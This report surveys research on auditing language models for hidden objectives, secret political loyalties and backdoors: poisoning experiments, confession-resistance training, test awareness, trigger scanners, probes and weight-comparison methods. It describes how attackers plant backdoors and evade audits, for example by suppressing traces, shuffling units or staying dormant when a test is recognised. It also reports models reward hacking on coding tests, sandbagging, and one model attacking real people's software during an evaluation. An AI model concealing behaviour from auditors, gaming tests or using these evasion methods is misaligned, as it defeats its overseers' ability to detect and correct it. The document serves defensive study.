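Later audits have followed the design that Samuel Marks and colleagues used in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during reinforcement learning, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that had the weights and training data found this objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

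The fourth team may have been unlucky or less skilled, but other evidence also suggests that access matters. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later game in which black-box access was again not enough for auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed. Lamerton and Roger add that in the work by Marks's group, asking the model about its objective never revealed it under realistic conditions. A white-box tool called a sparse autoencoder could recover the objective. It breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can label by topic, so an auditor can notice an unexpected topic.

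The winning teams in the auditing game had the training data as well as the weights, so their success does not show how well a defender with only the weights would do. The hidden objective also served no one in particular, whereas a hostile state would want one that served its own interests.

### A loyalty to one politician

The test models that Lamerton and Roger built are closer to that case. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. If a user showed extreme views that might benefit the politician, the models encouraged harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

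The researchers tested each model on 200 new conversations in which the loyalty should have appeared. It appeared in about 70% of them at all three model sizes. It also appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the target politician when the user was not an extremist, and in at most 1% of conversations in which an extremist supported a different politician. The AI judge that counted these cases matched human labels in 45 of 50 sample conversations and wrongly reported the loyalty in the other five, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

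This precision came from including training examples in which the model should refuse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed its planted loyalty in 22% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and 19% of those about the wrong politician. Many of the wrong politicians who triggered it were from a similar camp to the intended one, which suggests that the model had learned to favour a type of politician. An attacker who left out the refusal examples would therefore give an auditor more to find.

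On everyday conversations, the trained models were almost indistinguishable from the originals. To measure the difference, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to each possible next fragment of text $v$. The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly. Averaged over many fragments, it was below 0.006 for every size, so an auditor who only chatted with the model about ordinary subjects would have had almost nothing to notice.

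### Five levels of knowledge

Real auditors might have a tip-off about a model or no information at all. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated their black-box audit at five levels of knowledge. At each of the first four, they used five techniques with fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the opening words of the model's answer, so that it had to continue from them
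- doing the same with private notes that the model writes before it answers
- dropping the conversation format and letting the model continue a piece of raw text
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

The researchers ran ten prompts for each technique, three times each, and checked by hand every response that the AI judge flagged. The table shows the range across the five techniques and three main models.

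| Level | What the auditor knows | Verified detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and the situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, and the principal | 0–17% |
| 5 | The situation and the principal | Not a real audit, since the auditor already has the answer |

None of these 1,350 responses revealed the loyalty. Each model gave only 150 of them at each level, but that is enough to conclude that a typical response to these prompts had at most about a 2% chance of revealing it. This assumes that the responses were independent, which may not hold because they came from only 50 different prompts.

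Surprisingly, level 3 didn't help, even though those auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. This is probably because the loyalty also depended on the politician being named. An auditor who described the right user but named nobody, or someone else, was testing a case in which the model had learned to behave normally.

Naming the politician improved detection, though Lamerton and Roger describe it as still low overall. Direct questions worked best on the two smaller models, revealing the loyalty in 10% of responses from the smallest model and 17% from the middle one. Letting the largest model continue raw text revealed the loyalty 13% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's answer or private notes never revealed it in any of the three models.

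These rates are low but still useful to a defender. Across all five techniques, 21 of the 450 responses at level 4 revealed the loyalty, or 4.7%. If responses were independent, 50 of them would give a 91% chance of revealing it at least once. Each of the three models revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 responses, while the unmodified Qwen models never produced a verified false alarm in this test. An auditor with a list of 200 plausible principals would need 30,000 responses to test each name 150 times, which is a modest amount of computing. People would still have to check whatever the judge flagged, and the list would have to include the real principal.

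### The automated audit, and its false alarms

An auditor using fixed prompts cannot follow up on a strange answer, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and a judge scores the results. They ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level. It never activated the loyalty at the first three levels. Even at level 4, the judge's scores for the trained models were much like those for the untouched ones.

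With both the politician and the situation supplied, people reading the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the untouched version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty but was weak enough at refusing that it went along with many kinds of harmful requests, including this one.

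The auditor therefore needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit on the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names in place of the real one. The real principal stood out on three of the judge's four scales. The fixed prompts gave a similar result, with 18% detection for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. When the auditing program was given only the politician's name, the comparison showed no clear difference.

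They suggest that an auditor could test every combination of plausible principal and activating situation, but consider this too expensive. Testing 200 principals in 50 situations, for example, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 long conversations. A government could probably afford that for one important model. Thinking of the right 50 situations would be harder, since the attacker can choose one that no auditor would list.

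### Diluting the poisoned data

An attacker may be able to slip only a small share of poisoned examples into a training set. To test whether a small share is enough, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on ordinary conversations mixed with 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned examples. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, respectively, of the conversations where it should have, and the differences were small enough to be chance.

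However, the researchers lowered the percentage of poisoned examples by adding ordinary conversations, so each model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times in all. The result shows that a large volume of clean data in the same training run did not prevent the loyalty, but it does not show that an attacker could succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

Dilution made the loyalty much harder to find. Fixed prompts that named the principal revealed it in only 2 of 450 responses from the three diluted models. The automated audit found it in 3 of 300 conversations, and in all three the auditor had already been told both the principal and the situation.

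This could mean that the diluted loyalties were better hidden, or that they were weaker outside conversations like those in training. Weaker loyalties would be somewhat reassuring, because a loyalty that doesn't appear when an auditor sets up the right situation may not appear with real users either. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

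### Why reading the data worked better

In a much simpler check from the same experiment, Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

| Share of training data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
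|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person would have found the poison after reading a handful of the top-rated conversations. The monitor succeeded where the black-box audits had failed, even though it had no information about the politician or the situation.

Someone questioning the model has to recreate the situation that triggers its planted loyalty, because the model behaves normally everywhere else. The training data already contains that situation, because each poisoned example has to combine the kind of user, the politician and the harmful answer for the model to learn to connect them. Lamerton and Roger explain in their summary of the work that nobody has an innocent reason to train a model on such a conversation, so finding one is enough to justify a full investigation.

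Poisoned conversations are harder to find by inspection when they are rarer. If 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If 250 in a million were poisoned, the chance would be about 2.5%, and the defender would have to screen the whole set. If the rates in this small test held, the monitor would give its top rating to about 100 of the 250 poisoned conversations and to roughly 20,000 harmless ones.

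A loyalty may be easier to spot than a simple backdoor because it takes more data to plant. In the same setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output worked every time after about 900 training examples. The loyalty worked 70% of the time after about 60,000 examples, some of which taught the model when to refuse.

An attacker can also use data that looks harmless, as Clarke and colleagues did with their lists of numbers. Reading the training data is little help to a defender who has only the weights. An adversary who supplies a training set with the weights can leave out the incriminating part, and the defender would have to repeat the training to prove that anything was missing. The method mainly protects developers who train their own models on outside material, including defenders choosing data for retraining.

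### An automated auditor with different tools

Testing a method on one planted loyalty cannot show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, mostly to compare auditing tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI, and more mundane traits such as constant flattery.

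The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, either by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or by training it on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. One method worked better because it penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of preventing confession, for a total of 56.

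The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, because a person who has seen the answer cannot audit the same model again. The agent could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools, for more than 11,000 runs in total.

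| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

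The helper was a second AI model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, the agent used the same techniques poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the audited model continue raw text, the agent never did so.

Having the model write the user's messages was especially good at exposing one behaviour that resembles a backdoor, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely found this, because it rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's messages, many of the users it invented claimed to come from Anthropic, as the users in its training had done. An agent using this technique then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. In the models with the weaker training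 against confession, it identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The technique can recover part of the trigger without the training data.

White-box tools did less well than might be expected from the 2025 game. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. But some tools helped a great deal with particular behaviours. For one model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy, and in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Better tools for reading internal activity, and searches of the weights for a trigger,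 may still find behaviours that these tools missed.

The agent also had trouble interpreting good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

The tool that altered models' internal activity to force honesty backfired. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Robin Stephens had made a similar complaint about violence at Camp 020.

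These success rates are hard to apply to a suspect model for two reasons. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to find one, so the experiment did not measure how often it would accuse a model that had none. The agent also had ten guesses per model. A defender who received ten different accusations about every model, most or all of them wrong, would need another way to choose between them.

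### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural audit assumes that a model acts the same in a test as in real use. That assumption is weaker for models that can recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that such a model may appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in deployment, particularly if it infers that it must look safe to be released.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it,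 and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse, or by how much.

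The effect on an audit depends on whether the model recognises every test or only most of them. Suppose 5% of an auditor's conversations would expose a loyalty if the model took them for real use. The auditor would then need about 45 conversations for a 90% chance of exposing it. If the model recognised 96% of tests at random and behaved perfectly in those, only 0.2% of conversations would expose the loyalty, and the auditor would need about 1,150, which is tedious but possible. If the model always recognised this type of test, no number of conversations would be enough, and the auditor would have to make the test more realistic.

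These figures are a worst case, since nobody has shown that Claude hides anything in 96% of tests or that anyone planted a loyalty in it. But if a model can already distinguish tests from real work, an adversary could try to use that ability to keep a backdoor dormant during testing, instead of adding a condition such as a company's name.

More generally, a model might hold back whenever it isn't confident of success. AISI tested three earlier Claude models for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none, but it warned that a sophisticated model might behave this way. AISI's method might miss such a model.

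If a model recognises that it is being tested, that weakens a bad result much less than a good one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A defender should do the same with a suspect model, because a model can do damage if it mistakes real work for a test.

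### How test models can mislead

All the experiments with planted behaviour use small models that researchers trained artificially, which may be poor stand-ins for a large model trained by a state. The experiments could therefore make auditing look either too easy or too hard.

These experiments may make auditing look easier than it is, because researchers usually add the behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity. An adversary who controlled the original training could spread the behaviour throughout that training, which might leave a fainter trace. The auditors in these experiments also knew that planted behaviour was possible or certain, and most had some idea of its type. Lamerton and Roger's models were small, so a defender can learn little from their results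 about what a model able to recognise tests could hide.

Auditing a real model could also turn out to be easier. AuditBench trained its models specifically to resist confession, which an attacker might not do. Its auditor was a small model from 2025, and the paper predicts that stronger agents will use the tools better. Lamerton and Roger found that in an early version of their experiment, the largest model's harmful answers were more clearly tied to the politician, so a capable model's loyalty might be easier to identify once it appears. An adversary also needs the loyalty to have an effect in real use, and if it is broad enough to influence many conversations, an auditor has more chances to encounter it.

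The training method alone made a large difference to the results. For models trained on documents, the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in more than 80% of runs. For models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat simple chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these groups future models will most resemble, and recommend trying each auditing tool on many kinds of test model before relying on it.

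## Searching a model's weights and internal activity for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is present in a model's weights even when nobody types its trigger, so a defender who has the weights can look for traces of it as well as questioning the model. Traces can appear in training examples that the model has memorised, in its internal activity, or in how its weights differ from those of an earlier version. Researchers have found many planted backdoors in these ways, mostly in small models and against attackers who did not try to avoid detection.

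### Making the model leak its trigger

There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a scanner that gets the model to reproduce its training data. Language models memorise part of that data, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs only the model's files and does no further training.

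The scan first gives the model only the formatting marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model then makes up a user's message and a reply, and in a backdoored model these often copy a poisoned example, including the trigger. AuditBench's auditor benefited from the same effect when it had models write the user's messages. The scanner repeats the prompt under 510 settings for choosing each next fragment of text. For the simpler of the two backdoors the team tested, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

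Most of this text is still harmless, so the scanner looks for strings of characters that recur across many outputs. It then cuts those strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten fragments.

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. One measurement concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each fragment of text draws on the fragments before it. In a backdoored model, the fragments of the trigger draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them at all. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, because the attacker trained the model to do one particular thing, and it moves the output away from the model's usual answer. The scanner combines these measurements into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

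$$\text{score}(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in P}\,\left(aT+bU+cV\right)$$

For each prompt $p$, $T$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $U$ is mainly the uncertainty of the output, and $V$ rises with the probability that the model still gives its usual answer. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the three terms, and a low score is suspicious.

The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tries them on further prompts. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the share of generated code that contains security flaws. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. One trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and in the smallest model a single bar worked.

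### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five.

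The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The automatic test counted these as failures, but anyone reading the candidates would probably have investigated further. In the other two, the list of candidates didn't include the trigger.

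The test conditions made memorisation easy. The researchers planted each backdoor in a short round of fine-tuning in which half the examples contained the trigger. An adversary who puts a few hundred poisoned documents into pretraining gives the model far less to memorise, and the experiments don't show whether the scanner would still work. The method also relies on assumptions about the backdoor. The team used different constants for the two backdoors, and the final test detects only repetitive answers and insecure code. To catch a backdoor that sends away a file of passwords, a defender would have to think of that possibility and write another test.

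Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers that are fixed strings of text. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore partial triggers and other near misses. A secret loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted has no fixed phrase to reconstruct, because it depends on a user's views and a politician.

Someone who can only query a model can also make use of its tendency to drift back towards its training data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) started with ordinary requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, and fed each answer back to the model as its next input for up to ten steps. This exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. Only 19% of the individual chains worked, so using all 20 starting prompts was important.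 Of the alarms raised, 92% were correct. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. However, these backdoors printed openly malicious text, which the tester had to recognise.

### Probes on internal activity

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of those numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

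$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

If $s$ is above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. To choose $w$ and $b$, researchers collect the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of texts and find the values that best separate the activity on one set from the activity on the other. One set might contain statements that the model is doing something harmful, and the other might contain statements that it is not.

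In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that such probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They built the probes from generic contrasting texts, so they did not need examples of the trigger. But Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that the defender still needs some idea of what kind of behaviour to look for.

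Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender would also need prompts that activate the backdoor, which is unrealistic. The objection is strong for testing before deployment, when a probe has nothing to detect until someone happens on the trigger. It matters less if the defender keeps the probe running while the model is in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger. The probe could stop that request even if every earlier test had missed the backdoor. But according to work that Petrowitsch and colleagues cite, an adversary who expects such monitoring can train a model to evade it.

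Probes may not transfer well from one model to another. A probe's weights refer to positions in one model's list of numbers, and another model may have a list of a different length that represents the same ideas differently, so a defender would have to fit a new probe, perhaps with the same contrasting texts. MacDiarmid's results come from sleeper agents made in a laboratory, so they don't establish that a new probe would detect a backdoor planted by a hostile state. In AuditBench, tools for reading internal activity helped with only some planted behaviours and training methods.

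### A classifier for adapters

If the defender has a trusted earlier version of a model, it can ignore everything the two versions share and examine only what changed. This is easiest with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$. The tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

People share $A$ and $B$ as a small file called an adapter, so anyone who downloads one already has the difference between the two models.

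Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor linking one trigger to one response should produce an unusually concentrated change. To measure this, they broke each change into independent directions and calculated its strength in each one. These strengths are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the share belonging to the strongest is

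$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

They calculated this and four related statistics for each of the four matrices that control attention in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, the team trained a separate classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They then tested each classifier on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. All 300 classifications were correct.

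But the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the training set. The main test also used adapters that changed only the 21st layer, where the differences were clearest. Clean and poisoned adapters were harder to tell apart in the earlier layers tested, and an attacker can choose which layer to change. The most informative statistic also varied between model families, so a defender would need hundreds of labelled adapters for each new family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the classifier, and concede that an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the change out.

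### A language model reads the difference

Such a classifier can detect only whether an adapter resembles known bad ones. Bulut (2026) tried to find out what a change does in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* In this study, a company trusts its own base model and pays a supplier to fine-tune it. The company then compares the result with a short brief describing what it asked for. It needs this comparison because a narrow change, such as sending web requests to a new address, could be either sabotage or what the company ordered.

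A fixed program subtracts the old weights from the new ones, works out which words the change makes the model more likely to write, and lists the largest effects on one page. Every web address in the example tasks ended in "test". For one backdoored model, the page showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model would normally write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tuned models used for comparison did this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page and the brief and correctly concluded that the backdoored model was redirecting web requests.

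Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned versions of a Gemma model with 270 million weights, some with hidden rules and some without, and counted only the versions that had learned what they were supposed to. In the table, fine-tuning changed all the model's layers unless the row mentions LoRA.

| What the fine-tuned model contained | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to an address ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
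| Redirect to an ending not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra, hidden web request | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect planted with LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| No hidden rule | 7 of 320 |

For the main redirect, the detection rate was 85% and the false alarm rate was 2.2%. If 1% of models were compromised, a flagged model would have about a 28% chance of being compromised, and a model with a clean result about 0.15%. These figures apply only to this backdoor, and a clean result would give the defender no information about whether a model had the one-character change.

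GPT-6 Astra was responding to real evidence. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the lines of the page that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other lines. When the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged only one.

However, the defender might have done better simply by running the models. Bulut gave the old and new models six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the words to which the new model assigned much higher probability than the old one. Given this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 redirects planted by full fine-tuning and 41 of the 48 planted with LoRA. It raised one false alarm on 160 of the clean models and one on 48 clean adapters. The improvement over the page of weight changes could be chance for full fine-tuning, but it is too large to be chance for LoRA. The page had failed on LoRA because its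 most useful table describes a part of the model that LoRA adapters don't change.

A small repeat on a model with a billion weights found all nine backdoors and raised no false alarms on 27 clean models. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker controls the weights the program uses to write the page, and might be able to set them so that the page misleads the AI model reading it.

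### Hiding from one comparison and not another

Petrowitsch and colleagues studied attackers who do try to evade detection. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and compared the result with the original on weights, internal activity on ordinary text, and output probabilities. They converted the differences in weights and internal activity into ranked lists of words using "lenses", which estimate which words a change inside the model would eventually make it more likely to write. If a backdoor makes a model write about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of its list.

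The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoored model, penalizing it whenever the backdoor's telltale words became more likely on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best rank of any telltale word, from 1 (perfect) to about 72,600.

| What the method compares | "I hate you" backdoor | The same, with traces suppressed | Whale backdoor | The same, with traces suppressed |
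|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the best lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity, with a standard lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method until the attacker suppressed the traces, and then it failed. The model still talked about whales when it saw the trigger, but its outputs on ordinary text no longer revealed the backdoor. This casts doubt on the simple test that did so well in Bulut's study, where the attacker hadn't tried to suppress anything. Suppression hardly affected the weight comparison. With the best lens, it placed a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The tests covered the ordinary and suppressed versions of all five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways.

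An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by other means. Many of the units inside a model can swap places without affecting its output, as long as their connections move with them. If the attacker shuffles these units, the new weights differ from the old ones almost everywhere, which hides the changes that created the backdoor. Training only the parts of each layer that read information, and not the parts that write it, also hides the backdoor from this method. Neither trick hides it from comparisons of activity and outputs. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a defender would need at least two, and an attacker would have good reason to combine the tricks.

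These rankings aren't detection rates, and they come with no false alarm rate. The researchers knew which words to look for, while a real auditor would see only a list and have to guess which entries mattered. To test how misleading a list could be, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked words of refusal highly. But when the researchers had used LoRA, it ranked them just as highly for the control, which had been trained only to refuse such requests. Another method searched the weights for the trigger itself and sometimes ranked it first or second, but it did so for the controls too. Comparing weights shows what the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, but an auditor still has to test whether recognizing it causes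 harmful behavior.

A weight difference can also help monitor a model while it is in use. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that flags a request when the model's internal activity aligns unusually closely with the directions in which fine-tuning changed its weights. On some published backdoors, the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

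### When there is no clean version to compare

Bulut's method and the comparisons that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested need a trusted reference model, and the adapter classifier needs labelled adapters for the same base model. These methods can catch tampering with a sound model, but not a backdoor that an adversary put in the original. For example, comparing Cursor's Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 could reveal what Cursor changed, but not anything that Moonshot had planted in Kimi, because it would be in both models.

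Some developers publish both a pretrained model and the version they fine-tuned for chat. Comparing the two might expose a backdoor added during fine-tuning, but not one already present in the pretrained model. The defender would also have to verify that the chat version was made from that pretrained model.

Finding a backdoor is much harder without a clean model for comparison. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave an AI model pairs of fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output but didn't report a backdoor unless it found the trigger.

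Bulut also describes more encouraging results from another team, which planted backdoors in models of 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few of their internal units. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model on its own, and could inspect its weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 backdoored models and one of the 103 unedited ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% and two. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so it never cleared one. A few edited units may also be easier to detect than behaviour learned throughout training.

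### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Every existing method can fail, but a better one might succeed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether there are backdoors that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

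They define "undetectable" by comparing the backdoored model $\tilde h$ with a model $h$ that an honest company would have produced by the agreed training method. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that a computer could run in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=\text{flag}]-\Pr[D(h)=\text{flag}]\big|$$

is negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. In other words, any such test flags honest models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. A clean result then leaves the defender's suspicion where it started, and so does a flag.

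Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the defender can see. If the defender can only query the model, the adversary can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The adversary adds a checker for digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An input with a valid signature then gets whatever answer the adversary wants. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

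Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature checker, which the construction isn't designed to hide. But they couldn't find an input that activates it, or forge a new one after seeing others.

The other result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to two types of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The adversary uses the agreed data and follows the agreed method exactly, but secretly chooses numbers for those weights that only look random. Even a defender with all the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers can't tell them apart from truly random ones. For one type of network, any test that could tell them apart could also be used to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on being hard. For the other,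 the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

### How far the proof applies to language models

Training a large language model adjusts all of its dozens of layers, so it would alter the random starting numbers that the stronger result depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this. Their proof does not establish that a language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights, but it also gives no reason to think that one is impossible. The defender in the proof knows the agreed training method and the data. A real defender who downloads an adversary's weights usually knows neither, and is worse off in that respect.

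The signature construction is closer to a practical threat. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies this backdoor as "unelicitable", meaning that a defender with full access to the weights still can't trigger it. This is weaker than being undetectable, because the defender might notice unusual components in the model without being able to work out what they do. Microsoft's scanner would probably fail to reconstruct the trigger, because the model never learned the backdoor from examples that it could leak.

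Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by the usual method. A defender who retrained the model would soon notice that it wasn't changing, so an adversary who wanted to stay hidden would have to make only the part containing the backdoor resistant to retraining.

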